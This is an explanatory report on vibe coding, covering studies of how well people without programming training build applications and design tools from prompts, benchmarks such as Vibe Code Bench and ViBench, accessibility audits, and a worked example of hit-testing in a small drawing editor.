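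To test the second explanation, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each problem should contain. The grocery bill problem had eight, including the instruction to round. Students' final prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained every clue, compared with 40 percent when at least one was missing. The true effect of missing information may be larger, since some incomplete prompts passed only because they listed the expected answers or because the function's name revealed a clue.

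Students often didn't notice what was missing. Many changed the wording, got the same wrong result and changed the wording again. Students who fell into this cycle eventually solved the problem 30 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who didn't. This behaviour fits Dijkstra's old complaint that ordinary language hides mistakes.

These results suggest that the shop owner doesn't need to learn a programmer's vocabulary, but she does need to realise that she should include details like "the sheets are A4, with 24 labels each". A current model might round a grocery bill to whole pennies without being told, since nearly all bills work that way, but the layout of her label sheets is specific to her shop.

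### Vibe coding gets a name

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming in which the programmer can "forget that the code even exists". People soon used the term for almost any programming with AI. Google Cloud's documentation now distinguishes a pure form, which matches Karpathy's description, from one in which the user understands the code and can refine it.

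Software companies promoted the pure form as a way for anyone to make applications. Replit's chief executive claimed in 2025 that 75 percent of its customers never wrote a line of code. If correct, that figure shows who uses the product, but not whether they get what they want. Researchers have been slow to find out. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic papers and practitioners' writing, found that 78 percent of 144 sources presented vibe coding as something for novices or non-programmers. The review could not compare how novices and experts fared, because it recorded only which audience each source addressed.

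### The ETH Zurich study

Thorgeirsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested which skills predict success. They recruited 100 students from ETH and the University of Zurich and registered their main questions and analyses in advance. Each student received 55 Swiss francs for a laboratory session of an hour and 45 minutes. The students' average age was 25, and about half studied engineering or technology.

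The students had to build three small graphical applications by writing prompts. They explored a working sample of each application and described it in their own words, because they could have pasted a written description into the chat. In one task they copied an existing program, and in another they added features to one. Eight outside experts had proposed and rated ideas for these two tasks, which included a meal planner. The researchers designed the third task themselves, a toy program with meaningless labels. They expected it to depend more on writing skill, because the model couldn't rely on its training on familiar programs such as meal planners.

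The researchers built their own prompt-to-app tool for the study, with a chat on the left and a preview on the right. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that had done best in their trials. The tool blurred the code, so students could see that the model was writing it but couldn't read it. They could try the application, send further prompts and go back to an earlier version. The study therefore measured vibe coding with corrections rather than what people get from a single prompt.

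One of the researchers graded each application without knowing who had made it. Every core feature received one of four grades, from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". Colours and dimensions did not count, so an ugly application could get full marks.

The students also took three other tests:

- Twelve questions on computer science, written in pseudocode so that they didn't favour any programming language.
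- Sixteen puzzles that measured general reasoning, such as completing a series of letters.
- An essay of 300 to 450 words that explained a technical concept to an educated adult who was not an expert.

### How the students scored

The average vibe-coding score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the four grades are evenly spaced, that average falls between "below expectations" (0.33) and "meets expectations" (0.67). The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.19, and students' overall scores ranged from 0 to 0.83. Averages on the three tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.55, and at least one student scored 0 on each task.

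These scores are low for people with some training, but several students ran out of time when they were close to a solution. Late-2026 models are also much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and would probably produce better applications from the same prompts, although no model can copy a feature the student forgot to describe.

The vibe-coding score had a correlation of 0.39 with computer-science achievement and 0.29 with writing skill, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 15 percent for computer science and 8 percent for writing. Together the two skills accounted for 21 percent of the variation in vibe-coding scores, leaving most of the differences between students unexplained.

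For an individual student, a correlation of 0.39 means a modest advantage. A student one standard deviation above average in computer science would be expected to score 0.39 standard deviations above average in vibe coding. With a standard deviation of 0.19, that raises the expected score from 0.45 to about 0.52. Individual scores would typically differ from the prediction by about 0.18, so many students who were weaker at computer science would still outscore stronger ones.

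Students who reason well may do well at everything, which could produce these correlations by itself. The researchers therefore controlled for the reasoning test. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.417 with computer science and 0.352 with vibe coding. The calculation subtracts the correlation that these two links would produce on their own and then rescales the result:

(0.386 − 0.417 × 0.352) ÷ √((1 − 0.417²) × (1 − 0.352²)) = 0.28

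Controlling for reasoning test scores reduced the link with computer science from 0.39 to 0.28, which was still statistically significant, and the link with writing from 0.29 to 0.19, which was no longer significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for writing ran from −0.01 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with either no link or a substantial one. The reasoning test was short and not very consistent, so controlling for it probably removed only part of the effect of general ability.

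### What might explain the scores

More practice with AI doesn't explain why students with more computer science did better. Those students used language models no more often than the others, and the most frequent users scored somewhat lower. Frequent users also tended to write weaker essays, which may partly explain their lower scores.

Prompt quality is a better candidate. An expert graded the prompts without seeing the students' other results, and these grades correlated with the vibe-coding score more strongly (0.48) than either skill did. In a further analysis, prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and performance. This fits the idea that good writers succeed because they describe what they want more clearly, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and do not treat it as proof of causation.

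Writing skill mattered no more for the toy program with meaningless labels (a correlation of 0.24) than for adding features to a familiar kind of application (0.25), contrary to the researchers' one firm prediction about the tasks.

### What the study leaves open

Nobody in the sample resembled the shop owner, because students could take part only if they had completed an introductory computer-science course, used language models for programming and reached an advanced level of English. People without that background might score lower, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much. The correlations could also differ in the general public, whose skills vary far more than those of students at two universities.

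The study also doesn't show that teaching people computer science would make them better at vibe coding. Students who enjoy breaking a problem into parts may both learn more computer science and write better prompts, and a course might not give that habit to someone who lacks it. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to a course and later comparing them with the rest. Thorgeirsson and colleagues call for controlled studies for this reason.

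Experience may also affect what people do once the application runs. In February 2026, Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among professional developers, novices, and people with no formal programming training or professional experience. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code. But about 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only the group without training included people who never did. The groups are approximate because people classified themselves. Among those the researchers could match to a questionnaire from a month earlier, about a quarter had changed their answer.

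### A school-trips application in seven minutes

The Romanian primary-school teacher in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* did check her application, which was meant to manage school trips, including who had signed up and who had paid. Her request ran to more than 700 words in English translation, with details ranging from the menus to the minimum age of a pupil. Her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements.

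Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes, and publishing it took another three. The two authors tested it before asking for any corrections, so the result did come from a single prompt, but few non-programmers would write such a prompt or have an expert to improve it.

Much of it worked well. The Romanian was excellent, and the sample data included real schools and towns. The application did not allow duplicate pupils. When the teacher added someone to a trip, it listed only pupils from the right class. It also had a useful column she hadn't asked for, which showed whether each payment was missing or late.

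But she had asked for a database in Microsoft Access, and she got a website that imitated one. It had Access-style menus and even a button for compacting the database, but no way to download an Access file. Other faults were harder to notice. The calendar blocked birth dates that were too early, but the application accepted any date she typed, even one in the future. When she changed a pupil's birth date, the age stayed the same. In one table of totals, the headings were one column to the left of their figures. The testers could also move a trip to the year 1.

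The application came with a summary that listed the age limits among the enforced rules. A teacher who trusted the summary and always picked dates from the calendar might not have discovered the problem for months. The paper concludes that the code enforces all the requested rules, which contradicts its own test with typed dates.

The testing took more than 24 hours of work, about 200 times as long as the generation. The authors tested more than most people would because they were documenting every fault for a paper. The computer scientist built his own version in Access in about four hours. The teacher could not have done that, so her alternative to generating the application in seven minutes was to wait for him, as she had whenever she needed an application before.

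### A writing tool that could not write

Chen (2026), a reporter at the Chinese news site Zhejiang Online, tried something similar on 23 November 2026 for an article about whether ordinary people can make their own applications, *用Vibe Coding“手搓” 应用*. She asked WorkBuddy, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, for a tool that would learn the site's style from its articles and turn interview recordings into news stories. An "enhance prompt" button expanded her request into a more detailed one.

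About ten minutes later, she had what looked like a finished application, without having written any code. Reporters could add recordings, text and pictures, choose a type of article and save drafts. But when she loaded her own material, she found that the tool couldn't produce a story until it was connected to a language model. To connect one, she would have to get an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer to a paid online service, then set up a back end and pay for each use. To use the tool on her phone, she would also have to arrange file uploads and hosting. WorkBuddy's website had tutorials for these tasks, but she thought a complete beginner would find them difficult.

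Zhao Zhe, who has worked in the internet industry for more than ten years, told Chen that a complete novice easily gets stuck when a problem becomes complicated. He also said that someone who can't explain what problem the software should solve will get an "average" version of existing products.

Hosting was easier in the Romanian case, where Google AI Studio published the application in three minutes, so the difficulty of hosting depends partly on the product used. Chen needed a key and a budget because her tool had to call a language model every time it wrote a story. A label tool only has to arrange text on a page, which a browser can do on the shop's own computer without a key or a server.

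## 2025 to 2026: how often a one-prompt application works

The teacher's school-trips application and Chen's writing tool were single cases, so they can't show how often a request leads to working software. Measuring that requires making many applications from many requests and checking them all the same way. Some researchers have asked people to use and rate the applications, and others have had an AI agent click through each one and record what failed.

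### Three tools rated by people

*From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompt-to-app tools: Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio. The researchers wrote 96 requests in fields such as healthcare, law, property and education, some specific and some ambiguous. In September 2025 they gave every request to all three tools, producing 288 applications.

Nearly all of these came from a single prompt. In a few cases Bolt offered two options, and the researchers picked one at random. Replit occasionally requested an API key, which they got by following its instructions.

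The raters came from an online survey panel and needed no technical background. Each tried an application, then a second one that another tool had made from the same request. They rated both from 1 to 5 for clarity and ease of use, then looked at them side by side and chose between them. After the researchers removed careless answers, 205 raters and 1,071 comparisons remained.

| | Replit | Bolt | Firebase Studio |
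|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw the application appear | 68.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| Ease of use, rated alone (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| Comparisons won on ease of use | 26.0% | 31.7% | 42.5% |
| Comparisons won on trust | 22.7% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| Comparisons won on visual appeal | 28.9% | 36.8% | 45.5% |

Firebase Studio scored lowest for ease of use when people rated each application alone, but it won most often when they compared two side by side. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that only side-by-side comparisons are reliable. The differences were small with both methods. In the researchers' model, Firebase Studio had a 53 percent chance of beating an average opponent on ease of use, so the ranking is little help in choosing a tool.

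The first row of the table matters more, because about a third of the time raters saw no application at all. The ease-of-use scores leave those cases out, so the respectable 3.8 covers only the applications that appeared. Ortiz and colleagues see a "persistent gap between visual polish and functional reliability", which is plausible, but they ran no functional tests. Their raters spent a short time with each application, and nobody checked whether a saved record was still there the next day.

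The tools may not have caused all the blank screens. The researchers moved every application from the tool that made it to the cloud service of Quome, the company that funded the study and employed most of its authors. A few applications contained no code because the tool had failed, but others may have broken in the move, for example because they relied on a database that the new server didn't have.

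### How Vibe Code Bench works

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether applications work. Most of the team works at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The benchmark has 100 specifications for web applications, each under a page long and in non-technical language. They include a personal habit tracker, a parking-reservation service that someone might start a business with, and a tool for approving a company's purchases. An AI model drafted the specifications, and two product managers edited each one. The published scores come from 50 specifications that Vals AI keeps private.

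The model gets a specification and works for up to five hours without further human input. It can run commands in a terminal and try out the application in a browser. When it finishes, the benchmark tries to start the application on a fresh system and gives it a score of zero if it doesn't start.

A second AI agent then tests the application through a browser, as a user would. It follows written instructions called workflows and marks each step as passed or failed. For a social media site, one workflow is to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. The agent never looks at the code, so the builder can arrange the screens in any way that lets a user do what the specification described.

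An application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications. A workflow passes if at least 90 percent of its steps succeed. The average workflow has about 11 steps, so it can pass with one failed step. The rule is meant to allow for trivial faults, but it counts all steps equally. An 11-step test of a label tool would pass whether the one failure was a missing price or a missing confirmation message.

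### The results in March 2026

The best of the 16 models in the March paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8 percent, which means that about six in ten workflows passed in the average application it built. Of the applications built by the five best models, only 8.8 percent passed every workflow, and 12.8 percent passed none.

Scores were higher for simpler applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77 percent on tools for personal use and 49 percent on internal business tools. It scored 71 percent on applications that needed no outside service, but 30 percent on the seven that had to send email and take payments. A label tool without user accounts is at the simpler end of this range.

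Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows, across all 16 models, by what had gone wrong. In 47 percent of failures, the application lacked a feature that the specification had asked for, a fault that the person who wrote the request can at least recognise. Another 20 percent involved problems with logging in or permissions, and in 15 percent the application blocked something it should have allowed. Wrong data accounted for only 2 percent.

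Models that tested their work more while building scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number of times a model used its browser and its score. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26 times per application and made six flawless applications, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it nine times per application and made one flawless application. Testing plausibly helps, since a model can fix only the faults it finds, but the correlation doesn't prove this because stronger models may simply test more.

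Luck also affected the scores. The researchers had three models build six of the applications five times each from the same specifications. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19 percent across these builds, but 38 percent in a separate check of the grader, which used one fixed build of each application. The other two models scored about the same in both checks. Tran and colleagues found that most of the variation came from differences between builds, not from inconsistent grading. Someone who submits the same prompt twice could therefore get a noticeably better or worse application the second time.

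### From 61.8 to 93.8 percent

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard for the same test, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 11 November 2026, with 93.77 percent. Each application took the model 40 minutes and 37 seconds on average to build and cost $22.13 in model fees.

The leaderboard applies the same 90 percent rule as the March paper and still lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 61.8 percent, so the two scores are directly comparable. The share of failed workflows fell from 38 to 6 percent in about eight months.

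Quoting 93.8 percent on its own still overstates how often everything works, because a workflow can pass with a failed step. Vals AI found that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

Cheaper models improved as well:

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (best in March) | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
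| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | $8.11 | 37 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 87.7% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 83.7% | $0.05 | 3 minutes |

Meta's Muse Ember builds an application for five cents and easily beats the best score from March. It fails about two and a half times as many workflows as Claude Fable 5.2 but costs about 1/440 as much. At that price, the shop owner could order ten versions of her label tool and keep the one she likes best, as long as she can tell which ones work.

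Checking an application now costs more than building it. Vals AI spends $10 to $20 on grading each application, which is 200 to 400 times the price of building one with Muse Ember. The teacher and the computer scientist who tested the school-trips application found a similar ratio between the hours spent checking it and the hours spent building it.

### Help that a lay user would lack

For the models in this benchmark, Vals AI sets up a database, a login system, file storage, a test version of the payment service Stripe and a dummy email server, and supplies all the keys. Chen's writing tool stalled because it lacked one such key.

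The models also get help from instructions that the shop owner wouldn't know to write. The specifications name no technology, but Vals AI gives every model a separate prompt that specifies which framework, styling system and database to use. Tran and colleagues needed this uniformity to test so many applications consistently. They refined the prompt by trial and error to prevent common failures, and it includes an instruction to check that the application starts before submitting it.

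Prompt-to-app tools fill part of this gap because they come with their own instructions, hosting and usually a database, but how well they fill it varies. Vals AI ran most models in a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness, and also tested a few in products that people use. GPT 5.5 scored 70 percent in OpenHands and 58 percent in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83 percent in OpenHands and 77 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code, at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better in Claude Code. Because a benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, a customer can't use it to predict exactly how a particular product will perform.

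The specification is probably the biggest advantage. Tran and colleagues let a workflow test a feature only if the specification mentioned it or clearly implied it to a qualified engineer. Product managers checked this line by line. The shop owner's one-sentence request doesn't mention A4 paper, so a test for A4 labels would be unfair under these rules, even though her labels have to print on A4. Missing details can do a lot of harm, as they did in the freelance jobs that Li and colleagues adapted. Vibe Code Bench measures how well models build from a good one-page brief, and they will usually do worse with a hasty sentence.

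### How many products work completely

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the whole application works, which may matter more to a user than the share of workflows that pass. The benchmark was built by staff at Replit and Georgian, an investment firm that led a funding round for Replit in March 2026. According to Georgian's *Vibe Check*, they started with applications Replit's users had already made and wrote requirements for them in plain English.

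The best model on ViBench, Claude Opus 4.6, got everything right on its first try in 46 percent of cases. This result isn't directly comparable with the 8.8 percent in the March paper, where the same model was among the top five, because the two benchmarks use different applications and tests. ViBench also includes tasks in which the model adds a feature to an existing application. Those were easier when the existing code was sound, so the share for new applications alone was presumably below 46 percent.

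*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), published in November, is a harder version. An agent builds 17 web products modelled on widely used software, each through a series of feature requests. There are 241 requests in all, or about 14 per product. This is closer to how people use Replit than a single prompt is, but the results don't show how often a single prompt works. A browser agent then runs test plans on each finished product, 544 across the 17, and a product passes only if it passes every plan.

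The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. Small failure rates add up across a product's plans, as they do across the cells of a spreadsheet. The 17 products had 544 plans, an average of 32 each. If each plan has a 98 percent chance of passing and failures are independent, the chance that all 32 pass is 0.98^32, or about 52 percent.

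The reported 65 percent is higher than independent failures would produce, which suggests that failures cluster. If 98 percent of plans pass, a build with 32 plans fails 0.64 of them on average. If 35 percent of builds contain any failure, those builds average 0.64 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.8 failed plans each. One broken part may make several plans fail, as when a faulty login blocks everything behind it, or a few difficult products may account for most of the failures. The estimate is rough because the products don't all have 32 plans, and the 98 and 65 percent may come from different models.

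Clustering helps users because more of them get a product with no known faults, and for the rest, one repair may fix two problems.

The same sum shows why the size of an application matters so much. Suppose a simple label tool needs only five test plans:

| Chance that each plan passes | All 5 pass | All 32 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |
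| 99% | 95% | 72% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 94% |

A model that passes 98 percent of plans would get the small tool completely right nine times in ten, but the large product only about half the time. To get the large product right nine times in ten, it would have to pass about 99.7 percent of plans. This assumes that the plans for both are equally hard, but a design tool's plans could easily be harder than a booking form's.

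### From 3 to 53 percent

Catasta also compared three successive releases of one model family on the eight products Replit has made public. The share of builds that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3 to 53 percent, and the cost per build fell by more than half.

The underlying improvement was probably steadier than the jump in scores. If the 32 plans are independent, a score of 3 percent corresponds to passing about 90 percent of plans and 53 percent to passing about 98 percent, so the chance of failing a plan would have fallen from one in ten to one in fifty. An all-or-nothing score stays near zero while a model improves from bad to fairly good, then climbs steeply. Someone who checked only the first release could reasonably have concluded that AI can't build whole products, but that conclusion would have been wrong two releases later.

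Replit sells a prompt-to-app tool, so it benefits from evidence that such tools are improving quickly. But it also uses the benchmark to choose the models behind its own product, which gives it a reason to want accurate results. The headline figure, that at least a third of builds fail, is also poor advertising for such tools. Replit has published the grader and eight of the products, so others can check part of the work. The other nine stay private, which makes it harder for AI companies to train models on them.

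### How well the automated graders match people

All these scores depend on an AI agent marking steps correctly. Tran and colleagues checked its marking on 1,401 steps across 18 applications. Two people from a group of three tested each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it. The two testers agreed on 89 to 94 percent of steps, depending on the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's grader, agreed with the testers on 86 percent, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

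The choice of grader greatly affected the results. GPT-5.2 was one of the better models at building applications, but as a grader it agreed with the human testers on only 36 percent of steps. It cost 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so choosing a grader by price could have produced unreliable results.

Zhong and colleagues report higher agreement for ViBench, at 99 percent over 1,082 steps. Their grader controls the browser by writing small pieces of code and adapts to each application's appearance. But the two agreement figures come from different applications and instructions, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the method.

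Grading errors matter more under strict scoring rules. If a grader wrongly fails 1 percent of steps, a perfect application would rarely fail an 11-step workflow on Vibe Code Bench, because a workflow of that length can pass with one failed step. If every step had to pass, the application would fail the workflow about 10 percent of the time. The effect is larger when a whole product has to be flawless. Even if the grader wrongly failed only one plan in 200, about 15 percent of perfect 32-plan products would fail. Catasta says that ViBench 2.0 uses a grading protocol validated to keep its strict score reliable.

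### What a pass rate leaves out

Tran and colleagues did not measure security, visual design or code quality. *SWE-WebDevBench* (2026) tested more than the visible features of applications from six AI app builders, in three subject areas. It found polished screens that hid missing or broken back ends. No builder scored above 60 percent on engineering quality, and scores for handling several users at once went as low as 6 percent. That kind of fault would show up only when, say, the shop owner and her assistant changed the same price at the same moment. The sample is small, at 18 combinations of builder and subject, and the paper calls for larger studies before anyone generalises. Still, a single agent clicking through one workflow at a time would rarely encounter these faults.

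Passing every workflow also doesn't establish usability in the ISO sense, because the browser agent is not one of the intended users. In Vibe Code Bench, the agent has written instructions and up to 100 actions per workflow. It can search five menus for the print button, whereas the shop's Saturday assistant might give up and write the labels by hand.

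## 2025 to 2026: interfaces and design tools made from a prompt

In late 2026, a person with no design training can probably get a small design tool for her own use from one prompt, as long as she can tell whether it works. She is less likely to get a tool that colleagues can rely on, and a one-prompt replacement for professional design software looks unlikely for now. These are inferences, because the best evidence comes from related cases, such as products that make designs, audits of AI-made websites, and games built from a single prompt.

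### Products that make the design itself

Many people who want a poster don't need a tool for making posters. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, partly for people with "an idea but not a design background". The user describes what she wants in a chat, such as a slide deck, a landing page or a clickable prototype of an app, and Claude builds a first version on a canvas beside the conversation. By December every plan included Claude Design, even the free one, according to Anthropic's web page *Claude Design*.

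She can then drag and resize elements, comment on one of them, or move sliders that Claude has made for that design. A slider that changes the spacing on a poster is itself a small design tool, made without her asking for it. She can save the design as a PDF or PowerPoint file, or send it to Canva and continue there. Figma Make and Google Stitch also use a chat to produce screens and the code behind them.

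Companies get more from these products if they have a design system, which is a stored set of colours, fonts and reusable parts such as buttons. Claude Design can read a company's design system from its code and design files. It then builds with the company's own parts, checks the result against the system and corrects it before the user sees it. Figma Make also draws on the libraries that companies keep in Figma. A marketing manager gets a page in the right colours because a professional chose them earlier. If a hardware shop has no design system, the model has to choose everything.

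Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude Design* describes the first generation as "a starting point" and doesn't promise a finished design from one prompt. Claude may ask clarifying questions before producing that first version.

### How good the designs are

The Figma Make trial in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* compared 50 product designers with 50 product managers, who plan products but don't usually design them. Figma employees designed the trial, and an outside firm recruited the participants and supervised the sessions. Everyone had to convert a social media app to dark mode, add a menu item, and make a comment panel slide out at a click. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the other half edited by hand.

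Among people who finished the tasks, Figma Make saved managers about 23 minutes, or 35 percent of their time. It saved designers seven and a half minutes, or 17 percent, a result that was barely statistically significant. On the hardest task, the comment panel, access to Figma Make raised the share of managers who finished by 38 percentage points, from roughly 37 to 75 percent. The time savings may understate the benefit to managers because they exclude people who gave up, and more managers gave up without the tool.

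This is good evidence that AI helps non-designers carry out a design. But every participant had a picture of the correct result to copy and already used Figma at least once a month. They also needed several prompts, 5.2 on average for the comment panel. The shop owner has no picture of a good label, so she or the model must first decide what one looks like.

The usability firm Nielsen Norman Group tested that kind of decision in *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?*, published in November 2026. A model designed a form for rebooking a cancelled flight and a checkout for an online shop. For each task, it made eight designs from about 100 raw user comments and eight from a researcher's summary of those comments, which included recommendations. A person who didn't know which input each design came from scored the designs against a checklist.

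The designs met 69.5 percent of the criteria when the model had only the comments and 77.9 percent when it had the researcher's summary. A few passengers had complained about loyalty miles. None of the designs made from the raw comments showed whether the cancellation affected miles, but every design made from the summary did. The model could evidently design for the problem once someone had identified it. The firm sells training in this kind of research, so the result suits its business, but the blind scoring makes it more credible. The shop owner would supply neither comments nor a summary, so her design could easily score lower than both groups.

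An earlier test, Nielsen Norman Group's *Good from Afar, But Far from Good*, compared AI versions of a profile page with one by the firm's own designers. Detailed prompts and sketches improved the AI versions, but they still fell short without human revision. Newer products have fixed at least one common weakness. Chmiel (2026), in *How far does Claude Design get you?*, reports on a consultancy's trial of Claude Design on a dashboard with several views. The design stayed coherent from screen to screen, whereas most other AI tools lost coherence after the first.

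In blind preference rankings such as Design Arena, people instead compare two anonymous results for the same request and vote for one. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *WebCoderBench* that the votes reveal little about what is wrong with the losing result. The votes also can't show whether the winner still works after a week of use.

### Faults the owner may not see

In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI-made sites serve people with disabilities. Coding agents built 90 websites from written requests for a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. Automated tools then opened each site's pages, filled in its forms and checked it against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard.

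Of the 90 sites, 80 got a perfect score for doing what the request asked, but none was fully accessible. The average site had 80 faulty elements but broke only 3.6 rules, so most of the faults were repeats of the same few mistakes, and changing one pale colour might fix dozens of them. A small study confirmed that the faults affected blind users in practice.

Poor colour contrast was the most common fault and appeared on all 90 sites. The guidelines define contrast as a ratio. Each colour has a luminance *L* between 0 for black and 1 for white, and the formula is:

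contrast = (*L* of the lighter colour + 0.05) ÷ (*L* of the darker colour + 0.05)

Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5. Medium grey text with a luminance of 0.32 on a white background has a ratio of 1.05 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.8, which is too low. The shop owner may think grey prices look elegant on her screen, but a customer with weak eyesight can't read them on the shelf.

A computer can do this calculation instantly, but none of the agents ran an accessibility check. Accessibility came up in the reasoning in nearly half of the runs where the researchers could read it. Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with added instructions, known as Skills. One Skill that included a contrast checker cut the rate of contrast failures from 12.5 to 4.0 percent. A general accessibility Skill also helped, but it lowered the score for working features by 19 points on average. Neither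 Skill made any site fully accessible. Someone who adds "make it accessible" to a prompt may therefore get more readable text but fewer working features.

Commercial site builders have similar problems. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a research review, describes an audit of the AI builders from Wix and Framer. One of the test sites was for a school for the blind. Wix's sites always had text descriptions for images but averaged 33.6 errors.

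### What models miss when they look

An agent can inspect its own work by taking a screenshot, but vision is a weak point of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly every question at least once, but they often failed when a question was repeated or slightly changed. These failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped only to a limited extent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions on visual tasks that are easy for people.

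In a label tool, this could mean that the agent looks at a price touching the border and reports that the layout is fine. The agent can also check the layout with code. A browser provides the exact position and size of every element, so a few lines can detect text that sticks out of its box. Measurements are less useful for judging whether a label looks crowded or whether the eye goes to the price first.

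In *VISTA*, agents were told to study screenshots of the Figma design they were building, but in 44.5 percent of runs they never opened one. The rate was 71 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 22 percent each for Claude Code and Cursor.

Some faults appear only after several clicks. In *VideoVIBE*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people operate interactive websites that seven models had built from single requests, and catalogued 6,338 faults. The most common involved motion and visual hierarchy, meaning which parts of a page stand out. On one site, clicking "Begin Reading" opened a box on top of existing text and made it unreadable, which a screenshot of the first screen would not have shown. The researchers kept only recordings that contained a fault, so the total doesn't measure how often such sites fail.

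### Games from a single request

Most of these websites change only when the user clicks, but a drawing editor has to redraw the picture continuously while the user drags a shape. Games have to do something similar.

Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* publishes playable games, each built from one request by one of various models. They include a real-time strategy game, a flight simulator and a world of blocks like Minecraft. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 built these three in 46 to 48 minutes each, for $11 to $14 per game. Two months earlier, its predecessor Opus 5 took up to 90 minutes and cost $19 to $24 per game. Rašić used his phone to have one of the strategy games built.

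These games are good evidence that one request can produce fast, continuous interaction. A strategy game, like a drawing editor, has to work out which of many overlapping objects the user clicked. But Rašić gives no quality scores, and his notes mention a bug in one game that took a further request to fix. Games also have to meet fewer requirements than drawing editors, since players don't expect to undo a battle or print the result, and they don't mind if scenery is a few pixels out of place.

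VISTA found weaker results for ordinary controls. Across 14 AI systems, the average web score was 0.64 out of 1 for putting controls in the right place and 0.54 for making them work. In an audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1 percent of the web applications had at least one control that didn't respond. But the designs contained about 325 marked controls per application, so even if only 1 percent of controls failed independently, 96 percent of applications would have at least one unresponsive control. The 0.54 score is therefore more informative, and it suggests that a large application needs thorough checking before anyone relies on it.

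### A small drawing editor

Suppose the shop owner now wants to make her own signs and types, "Make me a drawing program for shop signs. I want boxes, circles, lines and text that I can move, resize and recolour." She is asking for a vector editor, which stores a circle as a centre, a radius and a colour instead of as pixels, so she can still move it later.

Real requests can be just as brief. Liu and colleagues collected 1,572 from an online AI service, and these averaged 314 characters even after experts merged any follow-up messages into the first. One is a single-sentence request for a minimalist timer that plays a sound when it finishes.

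Her prompt says nothing about most of what makes a drawing program pleasant to use:

| Left unsaid | A possible fault | When she would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | She can't pick up a thin line | First minutes |
| Undo | Reversing one drag takes 40 presses | First minutes |
| Keyboard | Backspace deletes a whole text box while she corrects a typo | First day |
| Zoom | Clicks miss the shape after she zooms in | First day, if she zooms |
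| Export | The sign is sharp on screen but blurry on paper | First print |
| Snapping | Boxes that should line up are two pixels apart | Perhaps never |
| Saving | Clearing the browser's data erases every sign | Weeks later |
| Shared editing | Her assistant's changes overwrite hers | When they first work at the same time |

Commercial products have similar faults. Anthropic warns that pressing Delete in Claude Design's list of layers removes whatever the user has selected on the canvas, which may be a different layer.

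The export fault is low resolution. If the drawing area is 800 pixels wide and the program exports it at that size, an A4 sheet printed sideways gets 68 pixels per inch. A sharp print needs about 300, or 3,508 pixels across. Because the editor stores shapes as descriptions, it can redraw them at any size without losing quality, but the code must specify the larger size.

### Finding the shape under the pointer

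When she clicks, the program has to work out which shape she meant. Programmers call this hit-testing. The browser reports where the pointer was in the window, but the shapes have positions in the drawing, and she may have scrolled or zoomed. The program therefore converts one into the other:

drawing position = (window position − position of the drawing's corner) ÷ zoom

Say the corner of the drawing is 100 pixels across and 100 down, and she has zoomed to 200 percent. A click at 500 across and 300 down then lands at (500 − 100) ÷ 2 = 200 across and (300 − 100) ÷ 2 = 100 down in the drawing.

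The program then checks the shapes from front to back and stops at the first one that contains this point. A box contains it if 200 lies between the left and right edges and 100 between the top and bottom. A circle contains it if the distance to its centre is no more than its radius. Because a line has no inside, the program checks whether the nearest part of the line is within a margin, perhaps five pixels on the screen, so that she doesn't have to hit the line exactly.

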